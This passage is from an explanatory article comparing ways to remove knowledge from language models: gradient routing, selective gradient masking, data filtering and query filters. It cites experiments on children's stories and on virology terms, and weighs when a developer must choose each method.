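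Thaker and colleagues argue that fine-tuning deserves the same suspicion, because others have often recovered knowledge it seemed to remove. They also point out that once a company publishes a model's weights, neither approach can take the data back from people who have a copy. Their argument is a fair defence of filters for a model that stays on the company's servers.

### Sending updates to a removable part

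Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control where a model stores what it learns. In ordinary training, every text can change every parameter. With gradient routing, the developer labels some of the texts, or single words in them, and adds a mask m to the update. For a parameter in the part of the network that will stay, the simplest version is

change = −s × m × g

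where g is the gradient of the loss, s is the step size, and m is 0 for labelled text and 1 for all other text. Parameters in the removable part always have m = 1. Labelled text therefore changes only the removable part, while the whole network still takes part in every prediction. After training, the developer deletes the removable part and briefly fine-tunes the rest on retained text to repair the damage.

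Separation during training could help with paraphrases that nobody labelled. Suppose the removable part has learned King's year of birth from labelled pages, and the model then reads an unlabelled page that gives the same fact in other words. With the ordinary loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, the push on that token's score is 1 − p. If the removable part already brings the probability of "1947" to 90%, the push is only 0.1, compared with 0.98 if the probability were 2%, so the rest of the network has little left to learn from that page. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

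By the same reasoning, separation during training works only if the removable part recognizes the new wording well enough to predict the answer. Small updates from thousands of unlabelled pages could still add up in the rest of the model.

### How far the labels reach

Cloud and colleagues ran the most direct test, using a small model with 28 million parameters and simple children's stories. The model was meant to forget stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, about 20% of the training data. They labelled varying shares of these stories and treated the unlabelled ones as stories to keep. They compared routing with data filtering, which means training a new model without the labelled stories.

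Whenever some stories lacked labels, routing raised the loss on forest stories more than data filtering did. The loss remained higher with routing after each model was retrained on 64 of the forgotten stories. When every story was labelled, data filtering resisted retraining best, and routing did no better than RMU once its general damage was corrected for.

A rival design supports their explanation. It gives the labelled stories and all the other stories separate modules and activates only one at a time, whereas absorption requires both parts to work on the same prediction. When some of the stories to be forgotten were unlabelled, deleting the module for the labelled ones made the model better at those stories, because the other module had learned from the unlabelled ones.

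The unlabelled stories were a random share of the stories to forget, so they closely resembled the labelled ones. Real labelling can miss a whole kind of wording. For example, a search for King's name would miss pages that call him only "the author of *Carrie*". The experiment doesn't show whether routing would absorb text like that.

Two other experiments used labels that covered only a few words. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed just the word "California" to a single component of the activations. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that component also included "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas". The effect was therefore broader than the label, although such words have similar representations in most models. The developer also doesn't choose how far the effect spreads, and someone who wanted to remove California might well want to keep Texas.

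The largest experiment used a model with 700 million parameters and 20 labelled words related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine". The table shows how much higher the model's loss was than before the deletion. The last column was measured after a short repair on general web text and then retraining on two virology documents.

| Test text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
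|---|---|---|
| WMDP's biology documents | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| The same, without the 20 labelled words | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| General web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Deleting the removable part at first harmed the model's predictions on general text more than on biology. The repair fixed most of that damage and left biology worse affected, as intended. Loss remained 0.182 higher on biology, which makes the average token about 17% less probable, and 0.032 higher on general text, which makes it about 3% less probable. The effect hardly shrinks when the 20 labelled words are excluded, so the deletion affected more than the model's predictions of those words.

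But a model that predicts biology papers 17% less well may still answer many questions about them. The labelled words also include "cell", "tumor" and "antibodies", which are common in ordinary medicine, and an average over general web text could hide worse performance on medical text. These figures also exclude any harm that routing did during training, because the baseline model was already trained with routing. In the experiment with children's stories, performance on the retained stories worsened in proportion to how much data Cloud and colleagues routed. One likely reason is that the removable part also learns from ordinary text, so deleting it removes some general ability.

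### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) develops gradient routing into selective gradient masking (SGTM) and looks for absorption in the gradients. Its hypothesis is that localization reinforces itself. Once labelled examples have established the knowledge to be forgotten in the designated parameters, unlabelled examples should produce stronger updates there too, even without a mask.

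The team trained a model on children's stories in two languages and measured the size of the gradients for each group of parameters. The kind of text to be forgotten mainly updated the parameters meant for it, as the hypothesis predicts.

The evidence is still indirect, because the model in this measurement had trained with perfect labels. The result shows where updates from unlabelled text would go once the separation exists, but not that the separation would form as cleanly with many labels missing. *Beyond Data Filtering* also cautions that the size of a gradient may not fully capture what an update does, and leaves the direction of the updates to future work.

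### Leaving the data out

Data filtering is the simplest form of separation, since the model never trains on what the filter removes. If the labels are complete, filtering produces the retrained reference itself. But the model learns from any page the labels miss as it would from any other, and can store what it learns anywhere in the network.

In the retraining experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, the new models could complete many of the deleted passages because of overlooked near-duplicates. Cloud and colleagues write that real filters often rely on blacklists and simple rules, and that automatic filters for toxic language can remove valuable writing from marginalized groups.

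Filtering also has the same problem as the chemistry curriculum, because a model might work out how to make a biological weapon from general biology. Cloud and colleagues suggest that routing might isolate a narrower ability than a filter can, but they concede that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on the same knowledge.

### Before training or after a request

The options differ most in when the developer has to choose them.

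| Option | Time of choice | Labels or list needed | What someone with the weights gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query filter | Any time, including after a request | The texts or topics to block | The original model, with all its knowledge |
| Data filtering | Before training | Nearly complete labels for the corpus | A model that learned only from what the filter missed |
| Gradient routing | Before training | Labels for part of the relevant text | A model without the removable part, if the developer deleted it before release |

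A query filter suits requests that arrive one by one. Preparing GUARD-IT took 1.3 to 10.6 minutes on one graphics processor. Pan and Wang added 20 requests to ICCU, each covering five TOFU authors, and the refusal rate for any earlier request changed by at most 0.02. The system refused 2% to 5% of the questions about the other authors throughout. The other option after training is to change the model's weights, using either a list or a person's name.

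Neither form of separation can help a private person who writes to the company a year after training, unless the developer had already labelled that person's data. A developer can't realistically create a removable part for everyone who might one day object. Separation makes more sense for subjects a developer can foresee, such as virology or cyberattacks. With gradient routing, the developer can also put off the decision to delete. Cloud and colleagues suggest monitoring when the separate part becomes active and using that to restrict who may use it, though the knowledge stays in the model as long as that part does.
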